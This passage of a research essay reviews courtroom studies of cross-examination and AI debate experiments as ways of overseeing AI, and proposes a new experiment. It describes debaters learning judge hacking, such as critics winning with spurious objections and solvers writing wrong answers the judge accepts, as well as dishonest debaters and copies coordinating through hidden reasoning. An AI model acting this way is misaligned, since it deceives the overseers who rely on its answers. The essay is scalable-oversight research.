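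The admission may have helped so little because accurate witnesses who received feedback can also say it influenced them, so it doesn't show whether a witness is accurate or mistaken. The experiment is fairly small and covers one source of error, so it doesn't directly contradict Turtle and Wells. But it is the better guide to sincere mistakes, because it tested whether viewers could tell accurate witnesses from mistaken ones.

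Courts can also teach jurors about memory instead of relying on questions to the witness. *Evaluating witness testimony* presents an online experiment in which mock jurors read a case with either strong or weak eyewitness evidence. Some received a basic warning from the judge, including that an honest and convincing witness may be wrong. Others received fuller training in how to assess such evidence, and the rest received neither. The experiment tested whether training affected verdicts and beliefs about eyewitness memory.

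### Jurors who have to judge experts

When a scientist testifies, jurors need to recognise bad research. Suppose an expert says that half the people who took a drug had a headache, and concludes that the drug causes headaches. Without a control group of similar people who didn't take the drug, nobody can tell whether half is unusual. If the control group is much younger, age is a confound, meaning that age rather than the drug could explain the result.

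After *Daubert*, judges are supposed to keep unreliable research away from the jury, but experiments suggest that they often let it through. In research summarised by the Association for Psychological Science, judges were no less willing to admit an expert's study when it lacked a control group, contained a confound or allowed the experimenter's expectations to affect the results than when it was sound. According to *Expert Evidence*, on the website of the psychologist Margaret Kovera, lawyers are not much better at judging a study's quality, and jurors without help miss confounds and experimenter bias. Mock jurors do notice some simpler flaws, such as a missing control group, according to Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors*.

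The evidence is mixed on whether cross-examination helps jurors recognize flawed methods. According to Kovera's website, it does not seem to make them more sensitive to such flaws. Her later work with Jacqueline Austin, published in 2015, had more encouraging results for missing control groups. A grant summary on Grantome describes that work as showing "promise" for teaching jurors about simple threats to validity, with other questions still unanswered. A lawyer can explain a missing control group in two sentences, but a confound takes longer, and jurors have to understand how the study worked before they can see why it matters.

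Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017), in *Individual versus group decision making*, gave mock jurors two opposing experts, one with strong research and one with weak. Every juror heard a cross-examination about matters such as the experts' credentials. Half also heard questions that exposed flaws in the weaker expert's research. These jurors were more likely to reach the verdict that the stronger research supported, because they noticed the difference in quality. Jurors who enjoy thinking hard also did better.

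Salerno and colleagues therefore have good evidence that a question about the research helps more than a question about the researcher. Every participant heard some cross-examination, so the experiment does not compare cross-examination with none. Salerno and colleagues also chose in advance which expert's research to attack. In a trial, the other side would look for flaws in the stronger research too, and might persuade jurors that a trivial flaw was serious. The experiment does not show how jurors would respond to two skilful attacks when only one was justified.

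Less expectedly, juries were more likely to reach the scientifically accurate verdict when members who already favoured it talked during deliberations about credentials and similar matters as well as the research. Those comments seem to have persuaded jurors who were not following the science, but jurors who favour the wrong verdict can cite credentials too.

Showing that cross-examination changes jurors' opinions is easier than showing that it improves them. In *How Cross‐Examination on Subjectivity and Bias Affects Jurors’ Evaluations of Forensic Science*, Thompson and Scurich (2019) gave jurors at a county courthouse a hypothetical case in which the main prosecution witness was a forensic dentist. Jurors found him less credible after cross-examination about how subjective his interpretations were and about irrelevant information that might have biased him. Because the experiment varied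 the questions but not the quality of the dentist's work, it can't show whether jurors would trust a careful dentist more than a careless one after hearing the same questions.

Cross-examination helps jurors choose between experts only if it reduces their trust in bad experts more than their trust in good ones. If jurors believe 80% of good experts and 80% of bad ones before cross-examination, and 50% of each afterwards, they have become more sceptical but are no better at choosing.

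Cross-examination can also cancel out testimony meant to correct a misunderstanding. *The Impact of Rape Myth Education on Jury Decision-Making*, a systematic review from 2024, discusses an experiment in which cross-examination reversed the effect of an expert's testimony. Critics replied that mock trials about other subjects had not found this, that the questions went further than a real court would allow, and that the participants never deliberated. These are fair objections, and the review calls for more realistic experiments on rape trials.

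### Bad testimony that nobody challenged

In real trials, the lawyer may never ask the question that would expose an expert's mistake. Garrett and Neufeld (2009), in *Invalid Forensic Science Testimony and Wrongful Convictions*, studied the trials of people whom DNA tests later cleared. They identified 156 whose trials included testimony by forensic analysts, and found transcripts for 137. Most of the testimony concerned blood and other body fluids or the comparison of hairs under a microscope.

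Prosecution analysts gave invalid testimony in 60% of these trials. According to the Death Penalty Information Center, this means their conclusions misstated the scientific data or had no data to support them. Seventy-two experts from 25 states gave such testimony. Defence lawyers rarely cross-examined these experts about it and rarely had experts of their own. Garrett and Neufeld found that judges seldom acted in the few cases where someone did challenge the invalid science.

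These trials all ended in wrongful convictions, so the study leaves out any trial in which a good cross-examination led to an acquittal, and it can't show how often questioning works. It does show that being able to question an expert does little to help a lawyer who doesn't recognise the expert's mistake and has nobody to point it out. Neufeld co-directs the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, but the main result comes from transcripts that others can check.

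### What carries over to AI debaters

The experiments on witnesses mostly measure how people report memories under pressure from another person. An isolated copy of an AI debater can read the text it is being questioned about, so it doesn't have to recall an event from eight months ago. It also doesn't get tired or want the interview to end. Zajac and Hayne's interviewer could press a child with a long series of questions, whereas a fresh copy has no information about earlier attempts to change its answer.

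The 2020 debate rules allow follow-up questions to a copy that has just given a vague answer, so a patient questioner could recreate part of the interview with a chain of questions. Confusing wording could work even in a single question. If a dishonest debater asks "Is it not true that the ice doesn't displace more water?", a copy might answer "yes" and mean either that it does or that it doesn't, and the judge would see that "yes" beside the question. A copy can protect itself by stating its claim in full, which usually fits within the 200-character limit. In the online experiments, people who explained their answers to questions containing "not" were also more accurate than those who only chose yes or no.

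The children who recovered their accuracy a week later suggest another safeguard. When a leading or confusing question produces a damaging answer, the debater's side could ask a fresh copy of the debater a plain version of the question and show the judge both answers. This would serve the purpose of redirect examination, which the 2020 rules lack. Re-questioning a child would require a new interviewer and perhaps a week's delay, but a developer could question a fresh copy immediately.

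The clearest advantage of AI debate over a trial is that each debater faces an opponent with the same training and knowledge. Defence lawyers in Garrett and Neufeld's cases usually knew far less about forensic science than the witness. AI debate is closer to a trial where each side has a capable expert. The debaters also argue mainly about the subject itself, like the lawyers in Salerno and colleagues' more successful condition, because neither has credentials that the other lacks.

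Equal expertise doesn't help when the debaters share a mistake. Two copies of one model may sincerely hold the same false belief about physics, much as a witness may sincerely remember the wrong face. The opponent may still attack the claim to win the debate, but it lacks the knowledge to show where the claim is false. Debate theory usually divides debaters into honest and dishonest ones. The debater making the claim fits neither category, because it is trying to tell the truth but is defending a wrong answer.

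Training may even add something like the feedback in Wells and Bradfield's experiment. If judges keep accepting a mistaken argument, training makes the model more likely to use it and perhaps to state it more confidently. Whether the model also becomes more certain internally is unknown, but a judge who takes confidence as a sign of accuracy would be misled either way.

The findings about jurors apply to debate more directly than those about witnesses, because the judge is still a person. Barnes and colleagues' argument for cross-examination requires the judge to recognise a contradiction and rule against the debater responsible. Mock jurors readily hold contradictions against adult witnesses, so a judge who recognises a contradiction seems likely to rule against the debater. But judges may punish an honest debater's badly worded answer as readily as a dishonest debater's change of meaning.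 In Lebensfeld and Smalarz's experiment, witnesses admitted exactly what a lawyer would have wanted when questioned, but the people watching still could not tell which witnesses were right.

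## Experiments with AI debaters and with human and AI judges

Researchers have rarely used isolated copies. Their experiments since 2022 have mostly tested plain debate or let someone question a model that can see the whole conversation.

### One model questioning another

*LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) borrows cross-examination from the courts to catch language models' factual mistakes. One model, the examinee, makes a factual claim. Another, the examiner, asks questions about it, sometimes follows up on the answers, and then judges whether the claim is correct. The same model can play both parts under different instructions. In one example, the examinee claims that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. When the examiner asks who the Greek god of marriage is, the examinee answers Hymenaeus, so the examiner rejects the claim.

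They tested this on 1,000 questions from each of four collections. On one, PopQA, ChatGPT answered fewer than half correctly. When it examined each of its answers three times and took the majority verdict, it caught 84% of the false ones, and 87% of the answers it rejected were false. Asking ChatGPT whether it was sure caught only 36% of the false answers.

Cohen and colleagues attribute much of their method's performance to the follow-up questions. They measure performance with F1, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of rejections that are justified. For GPT-3 on a collection of real user queries, they report that removing the follow-ups lowered F1 from 78 to 68.3. But the score of 78 came from a majority verdict over three examinations, and a single examination with follow-ups scored 68.5. If the version without follow-ups also ran only once, the follow-ups made almost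 no difference on these queries, and the improvement came from repeating the examination.

Unlike an isolated copy, the examinee could see its original claim and its earlier answers, so it could have kept its answers consistent. But most of its false claims were unintentional errors, which gave it little reason to do so. Cohen and colleagues also had the models invent false answers, and ChatGPT rejected between 87% and 99% of its own inventions by majority verdict. However, every claim in that test was false, so an examiner that rejected everything would have scored 100%.

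The method often failed when the examinee's mistakes agreed with one another. In one case, the examinee claimed that an octahedron has eight corners (it has six) and repeated the number when the examiner asked. Cohen and colleagues read 96 examinations and found that in about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, the examinee had given it other false answers.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) studies errors that a model repeats every time it answers the same question, and finds that several detection methods do poorly on them. A different model usually doesn't share the error. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. The overlap may be low partly because Llama is five times larger.

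An opponent from another company would therefore be more likely to detect an error that all copies of a debater repeat. But it would also be worse at predicting the debater's answers, and the case for the 2020 rules relies partly on such predictions.

*Cross-Examiner* (2025) automatically generates yes-or-no questions from a model's answer and explanation for a multiple-choice question, along with the replies that would be consistent with the explanation. If a model explained that whales must surface because they breathe air, a question might be whether whales get their oxygen through gills, and a yes would count as an inconsistency. The method compares each reply with the explanation, so it doesn't depend on isolated copies, but a model with a coherent false explanation would pass.

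Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested isolation without questions by planting 150 errors in 30 pieces of work, including code and technical documents, and having a language model look for them. A review in a fresh session, without access to the conversation that produced the work, achieved an F1 of 28.6%, compared with 27.1% for a single review in the original session and 21.7% for a second review in that session. The difference between the fresh review and the single review was not significant. An earlier version of the paper reported a clearer advantage over the single review, but that result came from the first of three runs. Removing a model's memory of the conversation may therefore help a little, at least when the model only has to review a finished text.

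### The judge as questioner

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used human debaters and let the judge question them. They recruited 19 people, including 12 students from New York University's debating team, to argue about science-fiction stories that the debaters had read and the judge had not. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, of which 250 could be quotations that the software checked against the story. After each round, the judge could ask questions, say which answer seemed more likely, and continue or end the debate.

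The experiment compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argued for an assigned answer that was wrong half the time. With human experts, judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, with no detectable difference between the two. The judge could ask questions in all four conditions, so the experiment measured the effect of adding an opponent but not the effect of the judge's questions.

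The judges' mistakes give some idea of what questioning can achieve. In 52% of the wrong verdicts after consultancy, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Careful questioning sometimes did get such evidence. In debate, the opponent could supply it without being asked, but the most common problem was that the honest debater left out important evidence, which happened in 46% of the wrong verdicts. In 29%, the dishonest debater had exploited a false intuition the judge held.

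Ambiguity was rarely a problem. The percentages imply that debates produced about 24 wrong verdicts, and only about two of these involved a question that hinged on slight differences in meaning. Michael and colleagues didn't find obfuscated arguments a significant problem either. A quotation from the story can settle many disputes about what happened in it, but not a dispute about what "the iceberg's displacement" means. Stories like these are therefore a poor test of whether isolated copies help.

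Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, measured the effect of the judge's questions directly. They used similar stories, AI debaters and human judges. Some judges read a finished three-round debate, while others could comment or ask questions after each round. Accuracy was the same in both conditions, which surprised Khan and colleagues because a judge who can ask questions can direct the debate towards whatever they are unsure about.

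There may have been little room for improvement. Human judges chose the correct answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 78% after consultancy and 60% with no help, and Khan and colleagues expected people with access to the full story to reach at least 89%. The debaters also saw the whole transcript with every question, so a dishonest debater could fit its answer to what had already been said. The result is good evidence that this kind of judge-led questioning adds little when both sides can quote from a text, but the experiment didn't test questioning isolated copies of a debater.

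Questions from a weak judge may even do harm. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, used 100 school-level maths problems and a small model, GPT-4o mini, as the judge. They compared a consultant that talked with the judge to one that only presented an argument, and measured how much better each did by arguing for the truth:

agent score difference = log p(true) − log p(false)

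Here p(true) is the probability that the judge gives the correct answer after hearing an agent argue for it, and p(false) is the probability that the judge gives the wrong answer after hearing an agent argue for that one. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, their natural logarithms differ by about 0.29, so an agent does better by arguing honestly. The actual comparison used a related score that cannot become infinite.

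The consultant that talked with the judge had less incentive to be honest than the one that didn't. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suspect that the conversation made the judge easier to manipulate. They describe the experiment as small and demonstrative, and it used only one judge model, so it provides little evidence about human judges.

The agent score difference addresses a weakness in most of these experiments, which report only how often the judge is right. A judge who believes whatever a model says will be very accurate as long as the model usually tells the truth, even though nothing would stop the model from lying. The agent score difference in this case is zero, because a lie works as well as the truth.

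UK AISI still lists the judge's questions as an open research problem. It wants to know whether asking questions helps people tell accurate answers from inaccurate ones, which questions work best, and whether people choose the most informative ones.

### Plain debate and what the judge already believes

In the story experiments, the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. In 2024, a team led by Zachary Kenton tested debate without that advantage on tasks such as maths, coding and logic. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports that debate generally did better than consultancy. But Carro and colleagues point out that it didn't consistently do better than letting the judge answer alone. It could reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

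*When does debate help a weak judge?* describes a similar test. A model answers a coding or logic problem, a critic agrees or disagrees and can give reasons, and a weaker judge decides whether the answer is correct. In the comparison, the first model defends its own answer without an independent critic. On such tasks, Ethan Elasky and colleagues (2026) found that debate helps only when the debaters can tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge, as Carro and colleagues report.

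Carro and colleagues' own experiment, from October 2026, looks at judges who start with a false belief. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic airliners and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). For each they wrote ten pairs of specific claims, one true and one false. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. Judges chose a claim before the debate and again after it:

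| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma are statistically significant. Consultancy left people's accuracy roughly where it was, at 51% before and 49% after.

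The improvement for people is less impressive than the percentages suggest. Of 92 people, 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterwards, which isn't clearly better than the 46 or so expected from guessing. Two other groups also read debates about the claims they were judging, before discussing them with others. Across all three groups, some 324 people, about 59% were right after the debate, compared with 48% before. That is clearly better than chance, though about two in five people were still wrong.

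The table also doesn't compare people and AI judges on equal terms. Most of the models could already answer the questions correctly, so debate had little room to improve their accuracy. Carro and colleagues therefore instructed some AI judges to hold a false general belief, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. Debate raised the accuracy of the misled Gemini 2.5 Pro judges from 4% to 20%, but accuracy fell from 17% to 6% for misled GPT-5.2 judges and from 13% to 8% for misled Claude Sonnet 4 judges. The instructions told the judges both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if they heard good reasons, so some may have stayed wrong because they were following the first instruction.

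Panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were no more accurate as judges than panels of three. Each panel combined copies instructed to hold the true general belief with copies instructed to hold the false one. When the copies discussed the debate, outnumbered copies gave up their answer more often if they were right than if they were wrong. The reverse happened in panels that mixed different models, though these panels also differed in the demographic roles that the models played.

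In 2025, Salman Rahman and colleagues had similarly divided human and AI judges by whether they held mainstream or sceptical beliefs. According to Carro and colleagues, debate helped people less in that study than in their own, although its human judges started with higher accuracy. AI judges assigned a persona did better than both people and AI judges without one.

In both studies the debaters argued for assigned claims rather than searching for the claims that judges were most likely to get wrong. Irving's rule for systematic errors addresses the danger that debaters will search for such claims. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their results concern average performance rather than the worst case.

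### Training debaters, and judge hacking

Training rewards debaters for exploiting the judge's errors. Researchers call it judge hacking when a debater learns to win this way.

Early experiments with debate were encouraging. Khan and colleagues had a model write up to 16 versions of each argument and kept the most persuasive. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because persuasion helped the side with the correct answer more, but they became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models by having them debate copies of themselves about long texts. AI judges were more accurate with debaters trained to win, but the same kind of training for consultants did not improve judges' accuracy.

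Later training runs produced more judge hacking. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which a model wrote solutions to maths problems and a critic argued against them before a weaker AI judge. The solutions became more accurate, but the critic also learned to win with spurious objections.

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a similar experiment with harder problems and more capable models. One model played both Alice, who wrote a solution, and Bob, who criticised it. A weaker model, which did not change during training, judged whether Alice's final answer was correct. The judge voted eight times on each debate. If it sided with Alice six times, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure how the debates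 were going.

When the researchers trained Alice without Bob, her reward rose while her accuracy fell, because she learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With Bob present, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with Bob, 72.6% without him, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. The gain of about two percentage points is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more because a developer who doesn't know the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

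This worked only after Kenton and colleagues limited the length of Bob's criticism. In early runs without a limit, he wrote more and more and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long criticism. A 150-word limit prevented this, but it also stopped Bob from explaining complicated mistakes. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably produces judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

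An even weaker judge was easier to hack, but letting Alice reply to Bob's criticism made up for this. This is another reason to add a similar turn to the 2020 cross-examination rules.

Using isolated copies of a debater might help against invented objections, but it would not help with a judge who prefers long texts. Alice could show her solution to ten isolated copies of Bob and ask each to name the first wrong step. If the solution has a real error, most copies should name the same step, whereas copies inventing objections may name different ones. Training could teach the copies to settle on the same invented flaw, but Alice would then know which step to defend.

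Training can also fail to find the strategies that work in theory. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models to play prover-estimator debate, the protocol designed to deal with obfuscated arguments. The models exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative play. Guan and Hou conclude that the usual training methods may not reach an equilibrium that exists in theory. Barnes and colleagues doubted that cross-examination has an equilibrium at all, so experiments on it would need to track the debaters throughout training as well as test them at the end.

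### The missing experiment

UK AISI notes in its research agenda that recent human experiments, such as Michael and colleagues', haven't used cross-examination, and asks whether researchers can replicate its benefit. "Replicate" overstates the earlier evidence, because Barnes and colleagues did not measure a benefit in 2020. UK AISI also warns that such experiments need careful design, because people can only imitate isolated copies of a debater.

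With AI debaters and human judges, the central comparison is easy to set up. The same debates could continue in three ways:

1. In plain debate, the opponent gets extra words to argue with and asks no questions.
2. In open questioning, the opponent asks a question and the debater answers with the whole transcript in view.
3. In cross-examination, the opponent asks the same question and an isolated copy answers it.

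The experiment needs the middle condition because, without it, any improvement of cross-examination over plain debate might come from the questions and not from isolation. Judges should also read the same number of words in each condition, because length alone can influence them.

The opponent should ask its question after saying which step it will attack, because the debater in open questioning then knows something that the isolated copy doesn't. If the opponent asked beforehand, both would have the same information and the experiment would find no difference.

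FindTheFlaws could supply the questions. It contains long solutions to problems in medicine, maths, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban, and experts have marked the errors. The experimenters would rewrite some flawed solutions so that the error depended on a phrase with two meanings, as in the iceberg debate. They would also record which step failed under each meaning.

They would also need claims that judges are known to get wrong. A separate group of people could answer short questions without any debate, and the experimenters could pick some that most of the group answered incorrectly. Barnes and colleagues' theory then gives different predictions for four types of debate:

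| | Judges usually get the final claim right | Judges usually get the final claim wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No planted ambiguity | Isolation makes little difference | Isolation makes little difference, and the dishonest side often wins |
| Planted ambiguity | Isolation helps the honest side | Isolation fixes the meaning, but the dishonest side may still win |

If isolation helped just as much without ambiguity, the theory would be wrong about why isolation helps. If isolation didn't help in the lower left cell, that would be strong evidence against the theory, provided that the dishonest debater had tried to exploit the ambiguity.

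A model told to lie may not lie well. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer as a consultant, but only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. Newer models may lie better, but experimenters should check. To make the dishonest arguments more persuasive, they could have people write the opening ones, or generate many drafts and select the most persuasive, as Khan and colleagues did.

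Researchers would also have to decide how much of its own private reasoning the isolated copy can see. Kenton and colleagues' debaters reasoned in hidden text before each visible statement, and copies could use such text to share a secret plan. Researchers could delete this text or show it to the opponent, and ideally would test both options.

Recchia and colleagues point out that a judge can reject a flawed solution for the wrong reason, so experimenters should measure accuracy and also ask judges where they think the error is. They should also run each debate with the dishonest side asking the questions, to find out how often an honest debater loses because one of its copies answers carelessly.

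Such an experiment is feasible. It would need about 290 independent judgements per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 70% to 80% in one cell of the table. Three conditions and four cells would require about 3,500 judgements in total. Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 human judgements for their study, including practice rounds.

A second stage could train debaters under open questioning and under cross-examination, with an AI judge as in Kenton and colleagues' experiment. The researchers would track the judge's accuracy during training and regularly give people samples of the debates. An advantage seen with untrained debaters might disappear once they learn which questions confuse an honest copy and which final claims the judge gets wrong.
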